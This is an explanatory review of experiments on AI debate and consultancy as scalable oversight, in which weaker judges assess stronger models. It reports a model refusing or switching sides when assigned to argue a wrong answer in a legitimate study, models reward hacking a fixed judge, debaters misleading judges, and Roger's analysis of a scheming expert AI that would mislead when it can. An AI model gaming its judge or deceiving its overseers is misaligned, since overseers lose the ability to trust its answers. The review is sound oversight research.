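But Gemma 7B judging Pro 1.5 is also the widest capability gap in the study, and the research is meant to prepare for wide gaps. If debate works only when the judge is fairly close to the debaters in ability, that is an important limit. Leaving Gemma 7B out is reasonable for estimating what debate can do for a moderately capable judge, but it would be a mistake when asking how debate might work for people supervising AI systems far beyond them.

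Results from only GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 also can't show whether debate becomes more or less useful as the gap in ability between judge and debater widens, because the two models were about equally good at judging.

### Images

When Pro 1.5 judged copies of itself on the image questions, debate and direct question answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11). A gap of about 6 points on a single task can easily produce a p-value that high, so the data are consistent with either a modest effect or no effect.

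The paper contradicts itself about consultancy on the multimodal task. The main text calls consultancy "significantly worse than other protocols", which would include debate. According to an appendix, debate and consultancy differ in accuracy with a low p-value, "though not for the multimodal case", which has only one task. Both statements appear in the July version and the NeurIPS version.

There are at least two ways to reconcile them. The main text may be loosely worded, and consultancy may have been significantly worse than the unaided judge but not significantly worse than debate. Or "low" may be stricter than "below 0.05". The test uses 10,000 random shuffles, so its p-values can be as small as about 0.0001. If the comparisons on text tasks came out near that minimum, the image comparison could be significant without its p-value looking low beside theirs.

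The abstract's claim that debate outperforms consultancy "across all tasks" is therefore well supported for text but less certain for images. This uncertainty has little effect on the main conclusions, because consultancy is the weaker baseline and the judge in this case was as capable as the consultant.

### Changes to the setup

Kenton and colleagues varied the procedure to see whether their choices had affected the results. Most of the changes made little difference.

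The team cut debates and consultancies from three rounds to one and found no significant effect on accuracy. In a one-round debate, both sides write at the same time, so neither can respond to the other. If judges do just as well with one round, any gain from debate comes from the opening speeches, and the rebuttals add little. This fits poorly with the original argument for debate, which was that an opponent will expose a lie. The team called the result a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, but thought trained models might learn to use the later rounds better.

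They drew a similar lesson from best-of-N sampling, which they used as a stand-in for training pressure. Judges given the best of four drafts were not noticeably more accurate than judges given a single draft.

Showing the judge six worked examples did not significantly improve its verdicts. Asking it to reason in writing before answering either made no difference or made it less accurate, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that a weak judge that writes out its own reasoning pays less attention to the better reasoning in the transcript.

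Accuracy also didn't differ significantly between debates with simultaneous speeches and debates in which Bob read Alice's speech before replying, which gave him the last word. Judges often favored one answer position over the other, more so in debates than under the other protocols. Judging every question with the answers in both orders reduced the random variation slightly but didn't significantly change average accuracy. Kenton and colleagues concluded that putting the answers in random order is enough, which halves the amount of judging.

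These checks make it less likely that an unlucky choice of settings explains the weak results on closed tasks. They also rule out some simple remedies. Giving judges six examples did not help, which suggests that if they lack practice at weighing debates, they would need something more substantial, such as training on the task.

### Stronger debaters

Kenton and colleagues tested whether verdicts become more accurate as debaters improve, as they had on the stories. They compared five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Pro 1.0, Pro 1.5 with one draft per speech, and Pro 1.5 with the best of four drafts. The debaters wrote only opening speeches. Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings drawn equally from the datasets, and the researchers converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, best known from chess.

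In their version, a debater with rating Eᵢ should beat a debater with rating Eⱼ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((Eⱼ − Eᵢ)/500)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 61% of the time. The researchers chose the ratings that best fitted the observed win rates. They gave each debater one rating for debates in which it defended the correct answer and another for debates in which it defended the wrong one. The difference between the two measures how much easier it is for that debater to argue for the truth.

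The same formula gives the judge's accuracy when a debater faces a copy of itself, because the judge is right whenever the copy with the correct answer wins. If having the correct answer gives a debater a 200-point advantage, the judge should be right about 72% of the time, and reaching 90% would take an advantage of about 477 points. The judge's accuracy won't rise if debaters become more persuasive but this advantage stays the same.

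All five debaters did better when defending the correct answer. Khan and colleagues had found that this advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive. In the new study it grew slightly on extractive tasks and showed no clear trend on closed ones. Overall judge accuracy also rose with the debaters' ratings on extractive tasks, while on closed tasks both ratings and accuracy varied less. Using the best of four drafts seemed to raise Pro 1.5's rating without significantly raising the judge's accuracy. Results were broadly similar with Pro 1.0 as the judge, although Gemma 7B's rating was somewhat higher.

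Both Gemini judges ranked GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general abilities would suggest. Kenton and colleagues speculate that a judge may prefer text from its own family of models. If so, a debater's rating partly reflects how closely its writing resembles the judge's, which makes a link between rating and accuracy harder to interpret.

### How the researchers weighed the results

Kenton and colleagues said that strong evidence for debate would require it to do significantly better than the judge answering without the article, and ideally at least as well as the judge reading the article. "We see neither," they wrote. That is accurate for all the tasks taken together, but it understates their findings on extractive tasks, where three of the four judges met the lower standard.

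They nevertheless judged debate more promising than consultancy and described the results as "weakly promising signs for debate." They remained optimistic mainly because neither the debaters nor the judges had been trained for debate, though the study didn't test whether such training would help. They said the key challenge for future work was to show an improvement over direct question answering, and thought that a limited amount of training for judges might achieve it.

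Julian Michael, who was not on the team but had led the 2023 human debate experiments, was more disappointed. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, he said that the DeepMind researchers had tried tasks without a hidden text and "didn't get positive results for debate."

By October 2024 the DeepMind team's description had also become blunter. Shah, who also worked on the July study, and colleagues wrote that weak judges with access to debates don't outperform weak judges without them when no information is hidden. They made no exception for GPT-3.5's small gain. They also found only limited evidence that stronger debaters make judges much more accurate, which they said must be true for debate to succeed in the long run. They thought the debaters' arguments were quite good and the models' judging was likely the weak point, so they planned to train better judges first and the debaters afterwards.

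The team kept working on the idea. Shah and Farquhar (2026) reported in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that most of their group's effort on scalable oversight, which they call amplified oversight, was going into experiments on various forms of debate, and that they had not yet published this work.

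## Why debate helped mainly when the judge lacked the text

In the 2024 comparison, most judges gained clearly from debate when the debaters could quote an article the judge hadn't read, and gained little or nothing when everyone saw the same material. Researchers have proposed four explanations:

- Debaters pass on facts that the judge can't get any other way. When nothing is hidden, they have little to pass on.
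- The judge can't follow the reasoning well enough to tell which debater is right.
- Developers trained the judges to answer questions, which is different from weighing two opposed arguments.
- The debaters know too little, or argue too poorly, to be of much help.

All four explanations may be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about supervising more capable AI. If debate helps only by giving the judge missing facts, it will do little for a person who has all the facts but can't make sense of them. If the problem is the judges' training or the debaters' skill, developers may be able to fix it.

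### Facts the judge could not get otherwise

Khan and colleagues tested this explanation most directly, using their science-fiction stories. They compared three versions of debate, in which the debaters could only quote the story, only argue, or do both. GPT-4-Turbo played every role. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone.

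Arguments lowered accuracy because they helped the debater with the wrong answer more than they helped its opponent. A debater can write a convincing false account of a story that the judge hasn't read, but its verified quotations must come from the story, where most of the evidence favors the correct answer. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because arguments are more natural for human judges and closer to how people use language models. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a questionnaire during the study, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations to decide.

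On the stories, the debaters largely served to search the text for the judge. Each had an opposite aim and picked a few passages from about 7,000 tokens, and the judge compared them. The opponent helped mainly by finding passages that the first debater had left out.

A later result supports this interpretation. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used the same kind of reading task, and its strongest baseline was double consultancy, in which the judge hears one consultant for each answer and the two never respond to each other. Double consultancy closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so most of debate's advantage came from the judge hearing a case for both answers, and rebuttals added only a little.

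Khan and colleagues had also tried debate with nothing hidden from the judge. With GPT-4 in every role on ten public benchmarks, debate was less accurate than the best ordinary way of prompting a single GPT-4 on every benchmark except TruthfulQA. They then used GPT-4 debaters with a weaker judge, Claude 2, but the debates didn't improve on Claude 2's own answers to tasks such as MMLU. The researchers suggested that a judge who can see everything may answer from its own knowledge and disregard the debate.

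GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, should offer a cleaner comparison, because the unaided judge faces the same kind of question whether or not the debaters have an expert's explanation to quote. If debate helps more when they have one, access to it must be the reason. Kenton and colleagues chart accuracy on both versions but don't discuss the comparison in the text, and the margin of error on a single task is wide.

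Even a clear difference would have two possible causes, because the explanation both tells the debaters which answer is right and gives them passages that a program can verify. Khan and colleagues' experience suggests that the debaters' knowledge matters. They expected debate to do well on GPQA, because GPT-4 answers fewer than 40% of its questions correctly and so has plenty to learn, but their debaters didn't know enough chemistry, physics or biology to build a persuasive case. They call this observation anecdotal. A version in which debaters could read the explanation but not quote it would separate the two causes.

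Hiding the text also leaves the judge much more room to improve. Khan and colleagues measured this with a ratio called performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (accuracy with the protocol − accuracy unaided) / (accuracy with the text − accuracy unaided).

On the stories, the gap between judging with and without the text was more than 44 points, and debate recovered about 60% of it. Closed tasks have no text to read, so the nearest thing to a ceiling is the stronger model's own accuracy. Gemini Pro 1.5 answered 84% of the closed questions correctly when asked directly. If a weaker judge scored 75% alone (an invented figure), the gap would be only 9 points, and a debate that recovered 60% of it would add about 5. The margin of error for the closed tasks as a group was about 3 points, so equally effective debate could look like a small and barely significant gain.

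This arithmetic may explain some of the weak results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, but it can't explain why some judges did worse after a debate. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, had the most room to improve on the closed tasks but lost accuracy.

### Reasoning the judge could not follow

To find out how debates go wrong when the judge has the same information as the debaters, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5, their strongest judge, had decided wrongly. Half came from PrOntoQA, the artificial logic problems, and half from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

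| Main cause of the wrong verdict | PrOntoQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| The judge made a logical error | 11 | 1 |
| The judge was inattentive and considered only part of the question | 0 | 2 |
| The debater with the correct answer argued badly | 1 | 2 |
| The question was ambiguous, and the other debater exploited this | 0 | 6 |
| The judge needed outside information to decide | 0 | 1 |

The PrOntoQA errors are the best evidence that the judge was the weak point. Suppose, for example, that a problem states that Fae is a cat, that every cat is a carnivore and that no carnivore is herbivorous, and one answer includes the step "cats are not carnivores". The opposing debater only has to point to that step, and the judge only has to compare it with the list of statements. In the actual transcripts, the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly, and the judge still ruled for its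 opponent.

Debate is supposed to narrow a dispute to one point that even a weak judge can check. In these cases the debaters narrowed the dispute, but the judge failed to check the point correctly. The judge was the same model as the debater that had spotted the flaw, so the model was able to find it. One difference is that the debaters wrote out their thinking before each speech, while the judge by default gave its verdict at once. But this can't be the whole explanation, because asking judges to reason in writing first made no difference on average or lowered their accuracy.

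On TruthfulQA the judge was less at fault. Half of its wrong verdicts were on questions with more than one reasonable reading, where the debater with the officially wrong answer used the reading that supported it. A person might well have sided with that debater too. These cases lower debate's measured accuracy even though the problem is in the questions.

The sample is small and includes only mistakes, so it can't show how often a debate corrected a judge who would otherwise have been wrong. It also covers two of the five closed tasks. Still, the pattern is very different from the one on the stories, where Khan and colleagues found that faulty logic contributed to only 2% of their human judges' wrong verdicts in debates. Inattention contributed to 25%, and weak evidence from the debater with the correct answer was much more common. Part of that difference comes from comparing people with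 a model, but the tasks also require different skills, since comparing two quotations takes less reasoning than checking a chain of deductions.

Khan and colleagues also thought the judge was the bottleneck in their trial with GPT-4 debaters, because Claude 2 deliberated poorly. They suggested repeating the experiment with a better generation of models. They also advised other researchers to use a judge at least as capable as GPT-4-Turbo, because weaker judges often fixated on trivial aspects of one side's argument. This fits a 2019 suggestion by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell that debate will help only judges above some minimum level of ability. If such a threshold exists, Gemma 7B was probably below it.

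The difficulty remains with newer models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people and models on questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and nothing was hidden from the judges. Each judge chose an answer, read a three-round debate and chose again. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct (p = 0.028), while those given a single consultant instead did not improve.

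The results for model judges were mixed. The figures below are for models that had no instructions about what to believe beforehand.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
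| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

The study's title overstates the contrast between people and models. People began below the 50% that guessing would give, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about the topic, and they finished only a little above 50%. Most of the models already knew most of the answers, so they had little room to improve. The clearest evidence about judging ability comes from Gemma 3 4B, a small model whose accuracy fell from 72% to about chance after it read arguments from a much more capable model. The 2024 comparison had found a milder version of the same problem with Gemma 7B.

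These results suggest that debate helps judges who lack knowledge but reason well enough to use the arguments they hear. This describes people judging unfamiliar science and capable models that haven't read the article. A small model judging a logic problem doesn't reason well enough, and a large model judging a question it could answer itself already has the knowledge.

### Judges trained to answer questions

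Kenton and colleagues' preferred conjecture was that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models trained mainly to answer questions. Their only attempt to give judges practice, the six worked examples, made no significant difference.

Khan and colleagues had already trained GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge on 569 transcripts from the human debates that Michael and colleagues collected in 2023. When the model learned to produce only the correct verdict, it became about as accurate as Claude 2.1, a stronger judge with no special training. When it also learned to imitate the human judges' written reasoning, it did worse. The researchers suspected that copying human explanations kept the model from learning to deliberate on its own.

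They also found that four worked examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by 6 percentage points but didn't help GPT-3.5. Four examples may be too few to teach a weak model a new skill, but enough to show a strong one what the task is. That would fit the null result in the later study, which mostly used judges of about GPT-3.5's ability. With six examples in its prompt, Gemma 7B failed to give usable verdicts on debates in three of the nine tasks, probably because the text had become too long for it.

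*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later used more thorough training. Arnesen and colleagues first trained a judge to give calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers it rates 80% likely should be right about 80% of the time. They then trained the debaters to persuade it. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters trained (p < 10⁻⁶). The judge had finished its own training before this gain began, so the experiment is better evidence about training debaters than about training judges.

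All of these tests used stories that the judge couldn't read. They show that practice can make a judge better at weighing quotations, but not that it would help a judge check a proof or a program. The conjecture was meant to explain why the 2024 study found little benefit from debate on those tasks, and it hasn't been tested on them.

Researchers at Google DeepMind still saw judging as an obstacle. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) wrote that judging a debate is more demanding than the usual rating of a model's answer, because the judge must reason about two opposed arguments. They added that people reason well but have limited patience and attention, and that language model judges "may need significant additional training". Another paper from the company, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues,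 2026), reported that a model could learn, but only slowly, to write critiques that persuaded a judge of the truth, and suggested that the judge was too "noisy and stubborn."

Studies have found both credulous and stubborn judges, and the two need different remedies. In consultancy, judge models often accept whatever they are told. On closed questions, a judge with its own opinion may keep it even after a good rebuttal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds the condition that the judge must check a critic's claims, which neither kind of judge does.

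### Debaters who were too weak or untrained

The debaters in the 2024 studies may have argued poorly in two ways, only one of which could explain the weak results on closed tasks.

Debaters may be bad at defending wrong answers, but this can't explain why debate didn't help, because a debater that gives up makes the judge's job easier. Khan and colleagues found that the problem was common on MMLU and similar benchmarks. A model assigned an incorrect answer would often concede, or admit to an error that it had slipped into its own argument, and rewriting the prompts didn't stop this.

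The debater with the correct answer may also argue poorly, either because it doesn't know why its answer is right or because it explains badly, and this would reduce accuracy. Khan and colleagues saw this on GPQA, but it was the main cause of only 3 of the 24 wrong verdicts that Kenton and colleagues examined.

Both studies used Elo ratings to test whether better debaters lead to better verdicts. Khan and colleagues' Elo formula uses 400, as in chess, while Kenton and colleagues' uses 500. A 100-point lead therefore means winning 64% of the time on the first scale and 61% on the second, so ratings from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

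On the extractive tasks in the nine-task study, judges were more accurate when debaters had higher ratings, but on the closed tasks the ratings made little difference. Kenton and colleagues thought this was probably because judges with no other source depend more on what debaters tell them.

How the stronger debaters won on the stories suggests another reason. Khan and colleagues found that they used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker models more often invented or repeated quotations. A debater's rating on this task partly measures how much genuine evidence it provides, so it makes sense that the judge's accuracy rises with the debaters' ratings. On closed tasks no program checks the claims, so a debater can win by sounding more authoritative, which helps a false answer as much as a true one.

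Ratings also depend on who is judging. Khan and colleagues had people judge debates by two weaker debaters, versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Model judges had rated the two debaters 139 points apart, but the human judges were about equally accurate with both. People and models apparently find different things persuasive, so ratings from model judges are a limited guide to results with human judges.

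None of these debaters had trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested such training on mathematics problems where the judge could see everything. One copy of a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family wrote a solution, and in the debate version another copy then wrote a critique of it. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was correct. Its verdicts served as the training reward, and the judge stayed fixed throughout.

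Without the critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a failure known as reward hacking. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training against the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers.

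This is good evidence that debate can help when nothing is hidden. It doesn't show that untrained debaters caused the weak results of 2024, because the earlier studies tested whether a judge answers fixed questions more accurately after a debate, whereas the training study tested whether a model learns to solve problems better when a critic helps the judge. The main benefit in the training study was that performance didn't collapse. Peak accuracy rose by 2 points, about as small a gain as those in 2024.

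The judge's weaknesses also mattered throughout training. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge favored length. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which they acknowledge may be too short for some explanations. When they made the judge weaker, the model without a critic learned to exploit it sooner, although an extra round of debate compensated for this. Better debaters can partly make up for a weak judge, but they will also learn to exploit its biases if the debate rules allow it.

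### Small changes to the setup

The two 2024 studies varied many of the same details, and their results sometimes differed. The first column of results below is from Khan and colleagues' tests on stories, and the second is from Kenton and colleagues' nine tasks.

| Change | Stories only | Nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| More rounds of debate | Strong judge steady, weaker judges less accurate after two rounds | No significant difference between one and three |
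| Choosing the most persuasive draft | More persuasive debaters and more accurate verdicts, up to 16 drafts | Best of four raised ratings but not accuracy significantly |
| Worked examples for the judge | Four examples helped GPT-4-Turbo and not GPT-3.5 | No significant gain from six |
| Judge reasons in writing first | Training on human reasoning lowered accuracy | No gain, sometimes a loss |
| One debater sees the other's speech first | Not tested | No significant difference |
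| Judging with the answers in both orders | Recommended because of strong position bias | Average accuracy unchanged |

On the stories, extra rounds of debate didn't improve accuracy, even for the strongest judge. Khan and colleagues inferred that the debater with the wrong answer became more persuasive to model judges as the debate went on, which partly offset the benefit of longer exchanges. In consultancy, by contrast, accuracy rose with more rounds, probably because a judge that has to keep asking questions becomes less willing to accept whatever the consultant argues.

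Khan and colleagues also found that taking the majority of three GPT-4-Turbo verdicts on each debate did raise accuracy, by 4 percentage points, which removed 19% of the errors. Voting works when a judge is inconsistent but right more often than wrong, because random errors cancel out. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point, since repeated votes only confirm a judge's tendency to trust the consultant. Some of the errors in model-judged debates are therefore random, and a developer can reduce them with little extra computation.

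These settings may still matter even though the larger study found no effect, because its margins of error were too wide to detect an improvement of 2 or 3 points. But none of the changes had nearly as large an effect as hiding the article from the judge.

### Is hidden text a fair stand-in for a stronger AI?

Much of the disagreement about these results is about whether researchers can learn anything about supervising a more capable AI from an experiment that hides the article from the judge. Khan and colleagues argued that this is the best available test, mainly because it forces the judge to rely on the debaters. When the judge can read the article, a correct verdict may come from the debate or from the judge's own knowledge, and nobody can tell which. Hiding the article removes most of that uncertainty.

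Withholding a long story from the judge also has practical advantages. The judge can be the most capable model available, so a poor result is less likely to come from the judge failing to follow the argument. A long story also contains passages that seem to support a wrong answer, so the debater assigned to that answer has something to cite and is less likely to concede.

The drawback is that the gap between judge and debaters is artificial, and Shah, Irpan and colleagues describe the problem for both common designs. Hiding information from the judge leaves its reasoning intact, but the future gap between people and AI will probably also include differences in reasoning ability and persuasiveness. Using a less capable model as the judge captures more of those differences, but that model may reason so poorly about the arguments that its verdicts are too noisy to train on. The gap between a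 small language model and a large one also may not resemble the gap between a person and a superhuman system. A small model has read widely but makes elementary logical mistakes, whereas an expert human judge would usually be less widely read but better at logic.

Hidden-text experiments also depend on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that without them, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was true, and the judge could not find out. They suggested that other fields could use other checkable evidence, such as a simulator for mathematics or experimental data for physics.

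Still, some real supervision problems resemble the experiment. A person overseeing an AI agent that has worked for days on a large program can't read everything the agent did, but can look up a line that a debater quotes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues list summaries of long documents and records of coding agents among the tasks that most need supervision methods. In these tasks, an AI that finds the decisive passage and an opponent that finds the passage it omitted could be useful even if the judge learned nothing about reasoning.

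The analogy fails when the evidence can't be quoted. Shah, Irpan and colleagues point out that a model may act on statistical patterns across a huge dataset, or on concepts learned from experience that can't be described briefly in words. No passage would prove a claim based on these to a judge, and an honest debater might be unable to explain why the claim is true. Debates over a story about an alien ship can't test this, because the text contains everything the judge needs to know.

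Choosing better tasks is difficult too. Shah, Irpan and colleagues write that some tasks are so simple that ordinary human feedback already works, while others are so complex that current models can't argue about them usefully. Debate should help most where the debaters can explore many possible arguments, and the short multiple-choice questions used in 2024 gave them little room to do so.

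## Letting the model choose which side to argue

In most of the experiments, researchers decided which answer each model had to defend, but a model in ordinary use gives its own answer. Kenton and colleagues also analyzed versions of consultancy and debate in which the model argues for the answer it would choose. Consultancy looked much better here, largely because the model was usually right. Debate kept a clear advantage over consultancy only on questions the model got wrong.

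### Why assigned sides distort the comparison

Assigning sides can do harm because models trained to be honest often argue badly for answers they think are false.

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an experiment that researchers at New York University abandoned largely for this reason. They wanted to know whether debate works when the judges know far less than the debaters, so they recruited five people who couldn't program. Each judge saw a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs. One output was correct, and GPT-4 had made up the other to look plausible. The judge heard either a debate or a single consultant defending a randomly chosen output. The test would be informative only if consultants defending the wrong output fooled judges fairly often.

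Human judges rarely chose the wrong answer in two small pilots. In the first, with GPT-4 Turbo and easy questions, they were right in all 10 consultancies and 8 of 10 debates. In the second, with Claude 3 Opus and harder questions, they were right in 9 of 10 consultancies and 8 of 10 debates. These samples are too small to rank the two protocols, but the consultants were clearly bad at misleading people. In one question, a function counted the sentences beginning with "I" in the input "Hello world", so the correct answer was 0. The consultant assigned to defend 1 told the judge that the function followed an abstract, metaphorical logic.

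Claude 3 Opus refused to help whenever its prompt hinted at misleading the judge, so the team removed every such hint. On easy questions it still often refused or switched to arguing for the correct output. It did both less often on harder questions, but there the copy defending the correct output also made more mistakes. In the second pilot, judges gave the correct output an average probability of 87.5% when the consultant argued against it, and only 66% when the consultant argued for it. Michael's team had seen a similar pattern with GPT-4 as the consultant.

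The New York researchers didn't treat any of this as evidence against debate. They concluded that a valid test needed a model that could mislead people persuasively, and they didn't have one.

Whether a model believes an answer may matter as much as whether the answer is correct. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates belief from correctness by using 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions with no agreed answer. The researchers asked each model every question five times, treated its most common answer as its belief, and dropped questions on which any model changed its answer after a rewording. Four models then debated one another in front of a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, and the same was true in consultancy.

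The judge's existing leanings may explain part of this result. It chose the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of repeated trials, regardless of who was arguing, so it seems to have favored one side from the start. If it shared many of the debaters' leanings, as models trained in similar ways might, then a debater arguing for the side it favored was often arguing for the side the judge already favored.

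Carro and colleagues also let the models choose a side. When a model first read a description of a judge whose character clashed with its own view, such as a vindictive judge for a model that put duty above retribution, it often switched to the side the judge would like. Without a description, the models rarely departed from their beliefs. A model that is free to choose may therefore pick the answer it thinks is right or the answer it expects to win with, and researchers have used "open consultancy" for both.

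### Roger's argument for open consultancy

In *Open consultancy*, which he published in March 2024, Fabien Roger considered an expert AI that may be scheming, meaning that it pretends to cooperate while pursuing aims of its own. It seems reckless to let such a system decide what to argue for. Roger argued that it can be safe if developers train the system to be as convincing as possible:

1. The expert picks a side of a question with two possible answers.
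2. It writes a justification for that side.
3. A judge who is not an expert estimates how likely the side is to be correct, and the expert receives that estimate as its reward.

On new questions, the side that the trained expert picks is the final answer, and the judge gives no verdict at all.

If the expert can make the correct answer more convincing than the wrong one, it earns the most reward by arguing for the truth, even if it would prefer to mislead. Assigned consultancy needs the same condition to do better than chance, so Roger considered open consultancy about equally robust. The exception is when the judge can't tell good justifications from bad ones, so the expert can make both answers equally convincing. A scheming expert could then pick the wrong answer every time, whereas assigned consultancy would still be right half the time. Roger replied that anyone who knew this about a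 question should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI.

Roger also argued that open consultancy can beat debate, because training averages out the judge's mistakes. As an invented example, suppose a judge rates justifications for correct answers at 60% on average and those for wrong answers at 55%, but luck often moves a rating by 30 points in either direction. In a debate on a single question, the wrong side will win almost half the time. An expert trained on thousands of questions learns that correct answers get slightly higher ratings, and picks the correct answer every time. Roger's own example is a judge who can read only Spanish, judging quotations that are mostly in other languages. If the expert doesn't know about this limitation, its best policy is to always support the truth, in case the judge can read the evidence.

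Open consultancy also lets the expert work out the answer before choosing a side. This helps when a mathematical claim can be settled only by a long calculation with an unpredictable result. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to do that calculation in front of the judge, because half the time the result will support its opponent.

Akbir Khan, the first author of the February 2024 study, objected in a comment that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. There may be no reason to expect c to exceed w when the judge hears only one side. A capable model could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one of them might accept either. In a debate the judge has to choose between them, and Khan thought most of the benefit comes from this comparison. If the wrong answer is easier to make convincing,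 assigned consultancy is safer than the open version, because a scheming model would use every opportunity to mislead. Roger agreed that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very capable AIs, but said only experiments can show when the difference starts to matter.

Another commenter, who had worked on the assigned experiments, replied that the even split was meant only for comparing protocols, because differences between them are hard to detect when the model starts out mostly right. The commenter also thought that the natural counterpart of open consultancy is a debate in which the model also picks its answer, and Roger agreed.

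Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy, with training, would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on the QuALITY stories, and a 50% probability that it would do so on the hard science questions in GPQA. The nine-task comparison does not test these predictions, because Kenton and colleagues did no training. Recchia and colleagues point out that Kenton's team uses "open consultancy" more broadly than Roger does, for any setup in which the consultant argues for its own choice and a judge evaluates it.

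### How the 2024 study built its open versions

Kenton and colleagues first asked Gemini Pro 1.5 to answer every question directly, giving it the article for extractive tasks and no article for closed tasks. They treated these as the answers it would choose, and used them to pick out the matching cases from their existing transcripts.

For open consultancy, they kept only the run of each question in which the assigned side matched the model's own answer. For open debate, they called the debater arguing for the model's own answer the *protagonist* and its opponent the *antagonist*. They discarded no debates, so judge accuracy is essentially the same in open debate as in ordinary debate. They used the labels only to track how often the judge sided with the model's own answer and whether that answer was right.

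The first published results for the open versions contained an error. Roger commented on the team's post that weak judges would have scored higher by simply trusting the consultant, which prompted Kenton and colleagues to check their code. They had selected transcripts by the weak judge's answers instead of the consultant's. They posted corrected plots on 11 July 2024. The main change was that judges were more accurate with an open consultant, and their accuracy now roughly equaled the consultant's.

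### A judge who always agrees

Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the correct answer on 88% of the extractive questions, 84% of the closed questions and 71% of the image questions. A judge that always agreed with it would get the same scores without evaluating its arguments. A weak judge that scores 84% on closed questions with an open consultant may therefore be evaluating the arguments carefully or just agreeing with the consultant.

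Recchia and colleagues found that people who consult a model can do worse than if they had simply accepted its answers. They gave 192 participants four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could talk to a model whose own answer was right on exactly three of the four. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time (p = 0.007).

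Half of the participants also read an argument for each answer before the conversation. This made them more accurate on questions the model had answered wrongly, but not significantly more accurate overall. They also moved less toward the model's answer in general, which is a disadvantage when the model is right three times out of four.

Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern with language model judges when they separated the questions Gemini Pro 1.5 got right from those it got wrong. Judges did slightly better with open consultancy than with open debate when the model was right, and much worse when it was wrong. The researchers reported that judges were equally convinced by the consultant whether the consultant was right or wrong. Judges in open debate followed the protagonist less often, especially when it was wrong.

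Which protocol comes out ahead overall depends on how the gains and losses add up on each type of task.

| Task type | Model's own answer correct | More accurate overall |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 88% | Open consultancy |
| Closed | 84% | About equal for the strongest judge, open consultancy for weaker ones |
| Images | 71% | About equal (one judge only) |

Debate had clearly beaten assigned consultancy on text tasks, but open debate did not beat open consultancy overall on any of the three task types. Judges in open debate were still much better at catching the model's mistakes.

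### When does debate's advantage on wrong answers pay off?

Let p be the share of questions on which the model's own answer is correct. Suppose that debate lowers the judge's accuracy by L points on those questions and raises it by G points on the rest. Debate is more accurate overall if

G × (1 − p) > L × p, which is the same as p < G / (G + L).

In an invented example, debate loses 5 points when the model is right and gains 30 points when it is wrong. Debate then does better overall only if the model is right on less than 30/35, or about 86%, of the questions. The table below applies invented judges that fit this example to the real shares of correct answers.

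| | Accuracy when model is right | Accuracy when model is wrong | Overall at 88% | Overall at 84% | Overall at 71% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 95% | 10% | 84.8% | 81.4% | 70.4% |
| Open debate | 90% | 40% | 84.0% | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Judge who always agrees | 100% | 0% | 88.0% | 84.0% | 71.0% |

Debate beats consultancy at 84% and 71% but loses narrowly at 88%. A judge who always agrees beats both protocols at 88% and 84% but loses to debate at 71%.

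The same formula applies to the real results. On closed tasks, the model chose the right answer 84% of the time and the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either protocol, so debate's gain on wrong answers must have been roughly five times its loss on right ones. On images, where the model chose the right answer 71% of the time, the ratio was about two and a half. On extractive tasks, the model chose the right answer 88% of the time and the judge was more accurate with consultancy, so the gain must have been less than about seven times the loss.

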